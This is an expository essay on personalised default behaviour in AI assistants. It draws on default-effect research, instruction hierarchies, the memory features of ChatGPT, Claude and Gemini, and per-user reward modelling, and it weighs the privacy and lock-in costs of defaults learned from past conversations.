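# Personalised default behaviour in AI assistants: learning it from a user's past interactions, and the privacy and lock-in costs

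## Defaults, and the kinds that are set for one person

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks from instructions typed in ordinary language. These instructions are nearly always incomplete. Someone who asks how to get a wine stain out of a tablecloth rarely says how long or how blunt the answer should be, or whether the assistant should first ask what the cloth is made of. The assistant still has to handle each of these points somehow, and its default behaviour is what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has given an instruction.

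An assistant that keeps no record of its users can have only one default behaviour for everybody. Memory, the product feature that stores information from earlier conversations and uses it in later ones, lets the assistant infer how each person likes its answers and make that their default. The user then repeats fewer requests. But the assistant may infer the wrong preferences, the company behind it holds a growing record of the user, and anyone who moves to a competitor loses the personalised defaults.

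Shops, airlines and insurers faced a version of this problem well before chat assistants existed. Researchers in marketing and behavioural economics studied how they handled it, explained why people stay with defaults, and sorted defaults into types, two of which depend on a person's own behaviour.

### Why people stay with a default

A default is what a person gets if they do not specify otherwise. Smith, Goldstein and Johnson (2009), in *Smart Defaults*, take nearly the same definition from earlier consumer research and add that a seller cannot avoid having defaults. A box on an order form is either ticked or empty when the customer arrives, even if nobody at the company thought about it. An assistant cannot avoid defaults either, because its answer will have some length even when the user does not specify one.

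People tend to end up with an option because it is the default, a tendency known as the default effect. Smith and colleagues give an example from American car insurance. In the early 1990s, New Jersey and Pennsylvania both made drivers choose between a cheaper policy and a more expensive one that included the right to sue. New Jersey made the cheaper policy the default, while Pennsylvania chose the more expensive one. In New Jersey, 21% of drivers bought the right to sue, compared with 70% in Pennsylvania.

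Smith and colleagues separate three causes of people keeping defaults. The first is implied endorsement, where people read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it, or as a sign of what most others choose. This is reasonable, and it can also lead people to reject a default, as when a buyer who distrusts the seller takes it for a trick. The second is cognitive bias, chiefly loss aversion, which means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. A person half feels that the default option is already theirs, so giving it up counts as a loss. The same person would cling to the opposite option if that were the default. The third is effort, since changing a default may mean finding, filling in and posting a form, while keeping it takes no effort.

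Effort cannot fully explain why people keep defaults. Two of the three authors had earlier run a web experiment in which people said whether they would be organ donors, and keeping the default took as many mouse clicks as changing it. When the default was not to be a donor (opt-in), 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% when the default was to be one (opt-out).

That 40-point gap was much smaller when Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with about 1,450 people in *Defaults versus framing*, having registered their method and analysis in advance. They found that 62.5% agreed under opt-in, 73.5% under opt-out, and 69.7% when people had to choose without a default. The default still had an effect, but the gap was 11 points. It was smaller even though rejecting the default took one more click than keeping it, which could have made effort matter slightly more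 than in the original.

They also repeated an older study about consent to further health surveys, where the default made almost no difference (61.1% agreed under opt-in and 60.5% under opt-out). The wording had a large effect, with 91.7% agreeing when the sentence was "Notify me about more health surveys" and 28.9% when it was a "do NOT notify me" version. Some of that difference may come from people misreading a yes-or-no answer to a negated sentence, but the result is still a reason not to attribute every response on a form to the default.

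### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues pooled 58 datasets that compared opt-in with opt-out, covering 73,675 participants, in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019). The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), which means the choices of the two groups differed by about two thirds of a standard deviation. In the studies with a yes-or-no outcome, the average difference was 27 percentage points.

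The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative. About 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. Defaults worked better in consumer choices and worse in environmental ones. They also worked better when the design suggested an endorsement or made the default option look like the status quo.

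The ease of leaving the default made no measurable difference, but this null result is weak because two coders rated each study's design for ease after the fact, and few of the studies varied effort on purpose. Governments do vary it. Chile used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, then began requiring a notarised statement.

The findings of Jachimowicz and colleagues have two other limits when applied to assistants. Their search ended in May 2017, before today's assistants existed, and they excluded comparisons between a default and a question with no default. Their figure therefore measures the difference between two opposite defaults, not how far either default moves people from what they would have chosen without one.

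A more recent estimate is in the same direction but less precise. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), which covers many kinds of intervention, puts the effect of defaults at d = 0.58, based on only 14 observations and with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00.

These figures are part of a wider dispute about nudges, which include all the ways of steering people by arranging their options. A 2022 meta-analysis of 447 effect sizes found an average of d = 0.43, but two reanalyses that corrected for unpublished results reduced it to about zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticises those corrections for using statistical models that assume true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Centring that curve near zero implies many negative effects that nobody has seen, which the models count as unpublished. The data are equally consistent with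 most nudges doing very little, a few doing a lot, and hardly any backfiring. Even under the models that produced the near-zero averages, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

The argument seems right to me only as far as it goes... 

far enough, that is, to rule out a single figure for what defaults do. Nobody can read off from this literature how many users would keep an assistant's usual answer length if they had a free choice.

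Effort is probably one reason users keep a default answer length. Typing "shorter, please" takes a second, but without memory the user has to type it again in every new conversation. Endorsement probably matters more, since a user who knows little about a subject may take a six-paragraph answer as a sign that the question needed six paragraphs. Loss aversion is probably weaker here, because few people feel that a particular answer length belongs to them.

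Why people stay with a default matters for ethics as well as for prediction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend well-meant defaults because anyone can easily opt out. Smith and colleagues accept this defence where people stay because of effort or because they take the default as advice. They reject it where people are unaware of the bias that keeps them there, because a person who does not notice a bias is not really free to resist it. They judge defaults by autonomy as the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines it: the capacity to have preferences about one's own preferences, which Odysseus showed when he had himself tied to the mast. By that standard, a default is fairly harmless if people know that defaults influence them and how to overcome that influence. Where people don't know this, Smith and colleagues want sellers to use what they know about customers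 to set better defaults.

### One default for everybody

The fullest list of default types is in *Nudge Your Customers Toward Better Choices*, a *Harvard Business Review* article for managers by Goldstein, Johnson and colleagues (2008). They divide defaults into "mass" defaults, which are the same for all customers, and personalised ones. They acknowledge that companies mix the types. Answer length is a convenient setting for illustrating each type.

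A benign default is a company's best guess at what would suit most customers and put the fewest at risk. One example is a Maxi-Cosi child car seat, whose shoulder straps fit through a lower pair of holes for newborns or a higher pair for older children. The company sells it with the straps in the lower holes because most buyers have a newborn and loose straps are more dangerous than tight ones. Parents will also notice if the straps are too tight, but may not notice if they are too loose.

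That last consideration also applies fairly well to answer length. Users can see at once that an answer is too long and say so, but they may never find out that a short answer left out a warning about mixing two medicines. A benign default for an assistant would therefore be usually moderately short, and longer where an omission could do harm.

Companies change this default. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI made its GPT-6 model more concise in ChatGPT for people on the Free and Go plans and people who had not signed in, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a feed of the company's announcements. The main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans did not change, so the common default a person got depended on their plan.

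Smith and colleagues suggest that companies find out what most people want by watching what people choose when they must choose and have no default. They add that knowing the majority's preference is not enough, because one mistake may matter more than the other. A family may care little if the organ donor register misses a relative who was willing to donate, but a great deal if it includes one who was unwilling.

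A random default assigns customers arbitrarily to one of several settings. The US government did this when it placed older people in prescription drug plans. The method suits cases where the company doesn't know what people prefer and no setting would hurt anyone, and it also serves as an experiment. Goldstein and colleagues describe a firm that sends half its marketing e-mails as plain text and half with formatting, gives every recipient a link to switch, and counts the switches. The maker of an AI assistant could start half its new users on short answers and half on long ones, then count how many in each group ask for a change. The result would help it choose a better common default, and might show which kinds of users prefer which length.

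With a hidden option, the company presents the default as the only choice although others exist. In 2008 Dell sold computers with the Linux operating system, but customers could reach them only through an obscure link. Nearly 30,000 customers voted on Dell's website for the company to put Linux on the main list. Hidden options can be harmless, and they spare beginners some confusion. A company can easily hide an assistant's options by accident. A chat window shows an empty box and no list of settings, so a user who has never thought of writing "answer in two sentences from now on" doesn't know they can choose the length of the answers.

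### Defaults for one person

A smart default draws on facts about a person or their group. An online form fills in the country code from the customer's internet address; a retirement plan proposes a mix of investments based on age and income; an airbag adjusts its force to the passenger's weight. Goldstein and colleagues insist that the customer must be able to opt out, since otherwise the setting is merely customised and no longer a default. (The airbag fits that condition badly.)

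A smart default for answer length might give shorter answers on a phone than on a desktop computer, or more technical detail to someone whose account lists them as an engineer. Smith and colleagues see the difficulty as gathering enough information, quickly enough, to beat the one-size-fits-all setting. Facts such as device and occupation predict rather little about how long an answer someone wants, since a doctor may want two lines on a drug dose but two pages on a tax form.

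Persistent defaults are based on what the same person chose before. An airline gives an aisle seat to a passenger who has picked aisle seats in the past, and a hotel gives a smoking room to a guest who once asked for one. Both companies assume that past choices are the best predictor of future preferences. Goldstein and colleagues recommend persistent defaults wherever possible, as an easy way to win satisfaction and loyalty. The main drawback they name is that preferences change. A guest who has given up smoking, for example, finds the smoking room an annoyance or worse. They suggest making it simple and transparent to opt out, and also mention reverting defaults, which go back to the common default after some time.

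If a user has asked for shorter answers in most of their conversations over two months, an assistant with a persistent default for length would begin the next conversation with short answers without being asked. The airline's task is easier because it can tell whether the seat a passenger clicked on was on the aisle. The assistant has to decide what "shorter" meant, and whether the request applied to all answers or only to the recipes.

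An adaptive default changes in response to the choices a person makes during one sequence of decisions. The standard example is the car configurator, a web page where a buyer chooses each part of a car. Someone who picks a powerful engine then finds a sporty three-spoke steering wheel already selected. Smith and colleagues extend the example to red paint, sporty wheels and performance tyres. They prefer this to selling fixed packages because the buyer can still change every item, and they expect it to make choosing somewhat less tiring.

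An adaptive default in the configurator depends on both what the buyer has just clicked and what buyers of powerful engines usually want. Goldstein and colleagues say that the second comes from the preferences of other consumers in the company's database. Hardwareversand, a German computer shop, used a stricter rule that didn't require guessing customers' tastes. At each step, its site removed the parts that were technically incompatible with those the customer had already chosen.

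An adaptive default for answer length might shorten the fourth answer in a conversation because the user cut down the second and third. It might also shorten it because the user writes in clipped half-sentences, if other people who write that way tend to like short answers. That would be a guess based on similar users rather than a response to something this user asked for. Either way, the change lasts only for that conversation, and the next one starts at the common length again.

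Personalised defaults can go wrong even when most customers like them. Goldstein and colleagues cite the TiVo television recorder, which automatically recorded programmes based on its owner's recording history and the habits of other owners. Some owners complained when it picked programmes they found objectionable. Smith and colleagues ask whether, when a smart or adaptive default fits badly, the company is to blame for a poor algorithm or the customer for passively accepting the result.

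The alternative to all of these is active choice, which means setting no default and asking the user. Goldstein and colleagues call it forced choice when the company refuses the product to anyone who does not answer. Software makers do this with licence agreements, and BMW made buyers pick an engine and an exterior colour without guidance. Asking makes sense where no default is obviously best, but people may choose badly when they first use a product, may regret the choice more because they made it themselves, or may give up on the product. An assistant that forced the choice would withhold its first answer until the user had picked "brief", "medium" or "detailed", and a new user who had not yet seen any answers would have little basis for choosing.

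### The decision tree and its privacy condition

Goldstein and colleagues turn their list into a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads a company to a type of default. Two of the questions are whether the company can tailor the setting to individual customers and whether it has data on individuals or groups that it can use "without raising privacy concerns". Unless the answer to both is yes, the tree leads to a default for everybody.

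On the personal side of the chart, a persistent default requires data on the customer's past preferences for the option in question and a safe assumption that the customer would choose the same again. A smart default requires demographic, geographic or similar information and a safe assumption about which option fits which profile. On the common side, the questions are whether the company is confident of a best guess, whether some settings could cause more harm or liability than others, whether testing several settings could reveal what customers prefer, and whether customers are better off not seeing the alternatives. The authors add that the chart cannot give definitive recommendations and that companies should also weigh profit, liability, customer satisfaction and social welfare.

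An assistant company can easily say yes to tailoring answer length, but the privacy question is harder than such a simple setting suggests. A preference for short answers is hardly a secret, but the assistant learns it from conversations that may also contain a diagnosis, a quarrel with an employer or a draft of a will. An airline can store a passenger's preference for aisle seats as a single fact, whereas an assistant that learns a preference from transcripts has to process everything around it.

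The chart also leaves it to the company to judge whether its use of data raises concerns, and companies misjudge this. In the article's opening example, Facebook began in 2007 to show members' purchases to their friends unless the members opted out. One purchase was a diamond ring meant as a surprise. A protest group gathered 50,000 members within days. Nine days after the launch, Facebook changed the default so that members had to opt in, and it later apologised. Facebook's members had not agreed in advance, and the chart has no question about prior consent.

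### Where default behaviour ranks among instructions

A default matters only when nobody entitled to instruct the assistant has said what it should do. Three parties can instruct it: the company that develops the model, the business that deploys it in a product, and the user. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, calls the deploying business the "developer", which could be mistaken for OpenAI itself.

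OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a "chain of command" in which every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level prevails in a conflict. Hard rules rank highest. Neither businesses nor users can override them, and they mostly forbid dangerous help, such as help with making a bomb. The deploying business's instructions rank next, followed by the user's. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, gives the full order at that time as platform, developer, user, guideline and, last, untrusted text. Guidelines are OpenAI's own defaults on matters such as style, and they rank below the user because they are meant to be overridden. For example, a user's request to be mocked for fun normally overrides OpenAI's lower-ranking rule against abuse.

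Suppose a bank puts an assistant on its website and instructs it to keep replies under 100 words. A customer asks for a full account of how a mortgage works. The bank's instruction takes priority, so the reply stays under 100 words. If the bank hasn't specified a length, the assistant follows the customer's request. If the customer hasn't specified one either, the default applies, and it matters only in this case whether that default is the same for everyone or fitted to this customer.

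OpenAI describes its defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, which is almost word for word how Goldstein and colleagues define a benign default. OpenAI lets defaults on tone and style shift in response to implicit signals, but defaults on truthfulness and objectivity can change only through an explicit instruction, because it does not want them to drift unnoticed. Answer length appears to belong with tone and style, so unlike honesty, it is a candidate for learning from behaviour.

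Anthropic's constitution for its assistant Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar order, with Anthropic first, then the businesses it calls operators, then users. The order reflects how much trust each party usually gets and is not a strict ranking. Operators can change or restrict Claude's default behaviours within limits that Anthropic sets, and users can adjust them further within the limits that the operator leaves.

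On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec and also shortened ChatGPT's answers for some users. According to Releasebot, the revision added guidance on memory and personalisation, changed some default behaviours and retired most of the detailed guidance on style. With fewer written rules, style probably depends more on the model's own judgement of what a given user wants, which memory can help inform.

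Memory also makes it harder to tell an instruction from a default. A user who has saved "always keep answers short" has given an instruction that applies to every later conversation. A user who wrote "shorter, please" once in March, after a long answer about tax, gave an instruction for that conversation only. By June, that request is only evidence of what the user might like, and an assistant that acts on it is setting a persistent default.

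## How an assistant turns past conversations into standing defaults

Training fixes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, and talking to the model does not change them. Only the context, the text that the product gives the model before it answers, differs between conversations. Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini therefore mostly means choosing which text about the user to put into that context. A company could instead fit the model itself, or the scoring model that helps to train it, to one person.

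A programmer asks an assistant for a Python script that removes duplicate lines from a file. The assistant sends the script with four paragraphs of explanation, and she replies, "just give me the code". Within that conversation, her remark is an instruction. For it to affect the answer to a question she asks next month, the product has to detect the remark, extract a preference from it, store the preference, add it to the new conversation and get the model to act on it.

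### From her remark to next month's answer

The easiest signal to notice is a request to remember something. ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in April 2024, took notes only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 4, 2026 announcement of its current memory system. "Just give me the code" contains no such cue, so the 2024 feature would probably not have recorded it.

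Her remark is a correction, and assistants sometimes lose corrections. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper about Gemini, gives the example of a user who says they don't usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Users can also rate how an assistant uses its memory. ChatGPT lists the past chats, notes or files it drew on below some answers, and according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, users may be able to mark each one as relevant or not.

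Simply using an assistant also produces signals about the user. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to print its summary of him. The output gave his average message length, his device, the age of his account and the share of his conversations that went to each model. It also classed 30 of his last 121 messages as "good interaction quality" and nine as bad. He had not knowingly supplied any of this. It is unknown what made an interaction bad or whether the label ever changed an answer.

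A month later the programmer's exact words would be hard to use, because "the code" meant one particular script. A language model has to restate them, either narrowly or broadly. "Wants code without explanation" stays close to what she said. "Prefers short answers" also covers recipes and tax questions. "Is an experienced programmer" is a guess about her, and could change answers in ways she never asked for, perhaps by leaving out a warning she needed. ChatGPT's summary of Willison's chats contained some broad restatements. He had asked it to play a dramatic pelican and a walrus with a Russian accent, and the summary noted that he "always expects practical and actionable content underneath the playful tone". He thought the model had interpreted his chats with fairly good taste.

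The restatement also depends on how much the model has read. A note written during the conversation is based on one remark. A process that reviews many conversations at once might find that she asked for bare code eleven times and for an explanation twice, which is better evidence of what she usually wants.

The product can store the result as a separate note or as a line in a longer profile. It can also store nothing new and search the saved transcript when necessary. A note stays the same until someone edits or deletes it, and OpenAI found that its saved notes tended to go stale. If the programmer takes up an unfamiliar language next year and wants explanations, the old note will still contain the instruction to leave them out. A profile that the product keeps rewriting may reflect the change.

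A stored preference has no effect until it reaches the context. Some products insert the record into every new conversation, and others search it and insert only what looks relevant. An investigation by Johann Rehberger persuaded Willison, who had first guessed that ChatGPT searched, that it put the summary into every new chat. Inserting the record every time has an advantage for preferences about style, which a search could easily miss. Such searches often turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and fetch the texts whose numbers are closest to those of the new question. If the programmer asks for a script that renames photos, the search may find old conversations about photos but not "Wants code without explanation", because that preference resembles no particular topic.

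Once in the context, the preference is text that the model weighs against the new question and the company's instructions, rather than a fixed setting. Those instructions can include how freely to use memories. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) varied them in a study where 87 people compared answers to their own questions, written with and without their stored memories. Participants preferred the answer with memory 43.3% of the time when the model was told to use memories only where they would meaningfully improve the answer, 38.7% under an ordinary instruction, and 34.6% when it was encouraged to bring in personal context whenever possible. A company can therefore change how much stored preferences affect everyone's answers by editing a few lines that users don't see.

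### Written instructions and saved notes

The programmer can skip most of these steps by writing the preference down herself. ChatGPT has a field for custom instructions, and 9to5Google (2026) reported a similar one called "Instructions for Gemini" in Gemini's settings. If she writes "for coding questions, reply with code only", neither the preference nor its scope has to be inferred. But she has to know what she wants and find the field.

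Saved notes build up one at a time. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests notes such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car". The recipe note is an instruction, while the car note is a fact from which Gemini has to infer that it should plan a day trip by train. When Gemini uses a note, it usually adds the label "Your saved info" to the sources under its answer, though Google warns that the label is occasionally wrong.

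ChatGPT's saved memories include both things the user asked it to remember and details it saved because they seemed useful. OpenAI recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* contrasts this with chat history. If a user once mentioned liking Thai food, ChatGPT may take that into account when they ask about lunch. By OpenAI's advice, the programmer should save her preference explicitly if she wants to rely on it.

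### ChatGPT's background synthesis

In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as saved notes. The summary that Willison published came from this version and had separate headings for how he liked ChatGPT to respond, what he had talked about and information about him. He objected to losing the control he had with saved notes, which he could browse and delete if they got in the way.

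OpenAI calls the process that produces this kind of memory "dreaming". The system reviews many conversations in the background and writes an updated account of the user, which can include details mentioned in passing as well as things the user asked it to remember. At first, dreaming supplemented the list of saved notes because it did not work well enough alone. The June 2026 version can work without the list, although some users can still switch back to it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. The system also revises the profile over time, so a trip planned for July becomes a past trip once July is over.

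With dreaming, the programmer's remark can enter her profile without her asking ChatGPT to remember it. She can read a summary of the profile and correct it, but according to OpenAI, the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. The list of sources under an answer may also be incomplete. She could therefore find nothing about code in her summary and still receive bare scripts.

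OpenAI has three criteria for good memory. It should carry useful context forward, so that someone who has described their underwater camera can later ask what to buy for "my photography setup". It should follow the user's preferences and constraints. It should also stay current, so that someone who has come home from Singapore no longer gets suggestions for takeaway there.

OpenAI scored three generations of ChatGPT's memory for paying users: the saved notes of 2024, the notes combined with the first version of dreaming in 2025, and the new version of dreaming in 2026. The Decoder reports that factual recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 71.3% in 2026, and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the 2025 score as 55.3%. The score for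 staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

The doubling of factual recall is thus relative to a two-year-old feature that mostly saved what people told it to save. The gain over the system in use just before was about 15 points, which is still large. The recall test uses prompts that require a fact about the user, and the model scores by using that fact correctly, so an assistant loses no points for bringing up a fact where nobody wanted it.

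The preference score is closer to the programmer's case. OpenAI counts three things as preferences: instructions about how to respond ("don't bring up Stan again"), personal constraints such as being vegetarian, and facts that make some answers more relevant, such as living near San Francisco. In its example test, a vegetarian asks for help with meal preparation and should get vegetarian dishes. A mistake there is easy to spot. It is harder to score whether an explanation was too long for a particular reader, so the newest system's 71.3% may not hold for style.

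### Claude's topic files and searches

Claude used to summarise a user's conversations every 24 hours and supply the summary to each new conversation outside a project, a design that Willison thought looked much like OpenAI's. In 2026 Anthropic replaced this design on all plans except Enterprise. Claude now saves each topic in its own short file during the conversation, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains. A user who mentions that a deadline has moved does not have to ask Claude to remember it.

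According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude remembers communication preferences and coding style, among other things, so it should save the programmer's remark. The settings list everything Claude remembers under "Topics", and she can open, edit or delete any file. By default, Claude does not save sensitive matters such as health, religion or politics. Because Claude writes the file during the conversation, based on one remark, its first guess may be too broad and could last until she corrects it or says something that contradicts it.

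On paid plans, users can also ask Claude to search their old chats. If someone asks what they decided about a database last spring, a tool call appears in the conversation. This is a request for another program to search the old chats and add the passages it finds to the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Claude then links to the chats it refers to. Search suits facts tied to a topic better than style preferences, because a programmer would have to ask Claude to look up how she likes her code, and it would be quicker to retype the instruction.

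Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, a workspace for related conversations. If a user prefers code without explanation in a work project, that preference can stay there and not shorten the answers she gets about gardening. Willison had asked for separate project memory in ChatGPT, and OpenAI added project-only memory in August 2025.

### Gemini's retrieval across Google's apps

Gemini can draw on written instructions, saved notes and past chats. Users in many countries can also connect it to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search, which Google calls Personal Intelligence. These connections give Gemini a much wider range of signals, so an e-mail about a job can lead it to treat the recipient as a software engineer even if they have never mentioned their work in a chat.

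Gemini 3 can process about a million tokens, or fragments of words, at once, but Venkatachary notes that a person's e-mails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Google's solution is "context packing", in which the model sends search requests to a retrieval system that finds relevant items and condenses them to fit. If a user asks about restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip, Gemini looks for the trip in recent e-mails and for past restaurant reservations that show what the user likes.

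Gemini first judges whether personal information would help with a request. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, that information includes the user's custom instructions, past chats and connected apps. Gemini answers general questions faster, without personalisation. This is sensible for a question about the height of a mountain but awkward for style preferences. A request for a photo-renaming script may also look general, and Gemini might then not apply the programmer's preference for bare code.

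Until recently, one way to find out whether Gemini had used past chats was to ask it. Google then introduced a memory summary, which Keverenge (2026) tried in November and describes in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*. It sorts what Gemini remembers into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit or delete entries and view a history of changes. The summary is officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge got it to work in a browser with a free account in another country. *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Google is also preparing a list of the text and images that users have explicitly asked Gemini to remember. The list was unfinished when Oberoi found it in October.

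### Which designs set a default

Memory features carry out users' standing instructions and also set defaults, often from the same list.

| Design | Where it is in use | How it behaves | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | ChatGPT's custom instructions, "Instructions for Gemini" | Instruction | All of it |
| Saved notes | ChatGPT's saved memories, Gemini's saved info | Instruction if the user dictated a rule; persistent default if the model inferred a preference | Each note |
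| Topic files | Claude | As for saved notes, but Claude writes most files unprompted | Each file |
| Summary in every new chat | ChatGPT in 2025, Claude's older version | Persistent default, with some material for smart defaults | In ChatGPT, only by getting the model to print it; in Claude, the whole summary |
| Search over old chats | Claude, Gemini | Persistent default, but only when the search finds the preference | Claude shows the search and links to the chats; Gemini tries to name its sources |
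| Background synthesis | ChatGPT since June 2026 | Persistent default that the system revises | A summary that may omit details |

The table has no separate row for smart defaults because the facts behind them are stored with everything else. Willison's summary included his country, device and subscription plan as well as his preferences. If ChatGPT gave him a short answer, it might have been because he was on a phone (a smart default) or because he had asked for short answers before (a persistent one), and he could not have told which from the answer. The same uncertainty applies to Gemini's saved notes, where "I'm an English teacher" doesn't describe how the user likes answers but may well change the answers they get.

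The model can also have trouble telling an instruction from a default. A user may have typed "Always keep answers short" and a model may have inferred "prefers short answers", but both reach the context as text. If the stored text doesn't record where each came from, the model may treat a guess as an instruction.

Dreaming works somewhat like a reverting default for facts with a date, such as a trip. A preference such as "wants code without explanation" has no date, so the passage of time alone gives the system no reason to drop it.

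### Fitting the scoring to one user

Developers commonly train assistants with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. It gives each answer y to a question q a score R(q, y). The usual assumption is that the probability of someone preferring answer a to answer b depends on the difference between the scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(R(q, a) − R(q, b))

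Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts R until the choices people made get high probabilities. When all users' choices are used to train a single R, the assistant learns a common default.

A per-user reward model lets the score depend on the person. In a simple version, φ(q, y) lists measurable features of an answer, such as its length and how much it explains, and each user u has their own weights w_u for those features:

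R_u(q, y) = w_u · φ(q, y)

Training then looks for the weights that make this expression as small as possible:

L(w_u) = −Σ log σ(w_u · [φ(q, a) − φ(q, b)]) + (λ/2)‖w_u − w‖²

The sum covers the comparisons in which this user preferred a to b, and it falls as the weights predict their choices better. The last term pulls their weights towards w, the average for all users, and λ sets how strongly. Each time the programmer picks code without an explanation over code with one, her weight on explanation falls. After one choice her weights are still close to the average, and after fifty they may be far from it. The assistant can then write several answers and send the one with the highest score, or the developer can train a version of the model for her whose answers score higher.

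*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses a reward model with the same weights for every user. The model scores an answer y to a question q using the user's memories M, giving R(q, y, M). The paper cites earlier work that fits the reward model more closely to each user by giving it a summary of the person or a representation learned from their choices.

The researchers had participants build a profile from their own ChatGPT accounts and supply about 100 recent questions. For each question, one of three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote one answer with nine retrieved memories and one without. The researchers kept each person's 15 pairs where memory made the most substantial difference, and participants chose the answer they would rather receive. Three days later, ten participants judged some pairs again. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time when their first preference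 was strong, but only 58.6% when it was slight. The researchers therefore used only strong preferences in their model, which left 291 pairs.

The researchers then had a language model generate criteria that might explain examples of people's choices. One run produced twelve features. Three were about memory, including whether the memories were relevant and whether the answer assumed too much about the person, while others covered form and quality. The researchers scored each pair on all twelve and fitted a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the choices. They always tested it on people whose choices they had not used to fit it.

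It predicted 72.8% of the choices. A language model acting as judge predicted 58.1%, or 59.6% when given the list of criteria, and the better of two versions of an existing reward model predicted 58.8%. Always guessing that people preferred the answer without memory would have scored 55.0%. The existing tools also favoured personalised answers more than the participants did. With access to the memories, the existing reward model chose the personalised answer in 81.1% of pairs, whereas the participants chose it in 45.0%. Tuning an assistant to such a tool would probably make it use memories more than its users want.

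The gain looks smaller against a tougher comparison. Participants mostly disliked Gemini's use of memory and mostly liked Claude's, so a rule that always guessed the more common choice for the model that wrote the pair would have been right about 64% of the time, based on the paper's breakdown of the 291 pairs. The new reward model beats that rule by eight or nine percentage points. So far the researchers have used it only to predict choices, not to train an assistant.

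The programmer might want her own weights because these describe the participants as a group. The two largest favoured the personalised answer when it had more headings and when it was longer than the other one, whereas she asked for a short answer with nothing around the code. Memory relevance came third. The researchers warn that preferences learned across people may not match one person's expectations. If they had fitted weights to her alone, the result would have been a persistent default in the strict sense.

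A user would find a default harder to inspect if it existed only as changes to a large model's weights than if it were written as a note, because the weights contain no sentences she could read. A dozen weights with names like "length" and "headings" would be easier to inspect. A company could put them on a settings page, where she could see that her weight for explanation was very low and raise it before starting on a new programming language.

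## When past behaviour is good enough evidence to set a default

The programmer wrote "just give me the code" once. If her assistant leaves out explanations from then on, she may save a little reading every day, or she may miss a warning that a script deletes the original file. A learned default is justified only if her past behaviour predicts her next request better than a guess about users in general would, and by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of learning and storing it.

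### Decision costs and error costs

*Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* (Sunstein, 2012) compares the three approaches by their decision costs and error costs. Decision costs are the time and effort of choosing, including the company's effort in explaining the options. Error costs are what people lose when they end up with the wrong option.

A single default for everyone keeps the effort of deciding low, but people with unusual needs either get the wrong option or have to opt out. Active choice lets people choose what suits them and protects them from defaults set by an ignorant or self-interested company. But it takes time, and in technical matters people may choose worse than an expert would have chosen for them. Sunstein prefers a single default when the subject is confusing, people would rather not choose and their needs are alike, and active choice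 when the company knows little, the subject is familiar, and people differ and like to choose.

Personalised defaults could lead to few errors with little effort. Sunstein prefers them to a single default for everyone when people differ in relevant ways. He also prefers them to active choice, provided they are accurate, people can opt out and whoever sets them is trustworthy.

Answer length seems to suit a personalised default. Users prefer different lengths, they can tell when an answer is tiresome, and hardly anyone wants to pick a length before every reply. It is harder to predict accurately what each user wants. Sunstein points out that spouses and close friends set defaults for each other all the time, when they order in a restaurant or steer a conversation, but he warns in a footnote that people often misjudge what their family and friends like. An assistant with two months of chats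 has far less to go on than a spouse does.

His first reservation is about privacy, because a company has to know people's past choices in order to use them. He expects people to mind less if the company knows their choices than if it reveals them to others, and suggests personalising the privacy settings too, so that someone who guards her privacy gets protective defaults. The company would still have to study her behaviour to set those defaults. His second reservation is that personalised defaults don't promote learning, because people who get more of what they had before don't find out about the other options, as they would if they had to choose. In the 2012 draft he wrote that personalised defaults have "almost all" of the advantages of active choice, but he changed this to "most (not all)" in the published version, *Deciding by Default*.

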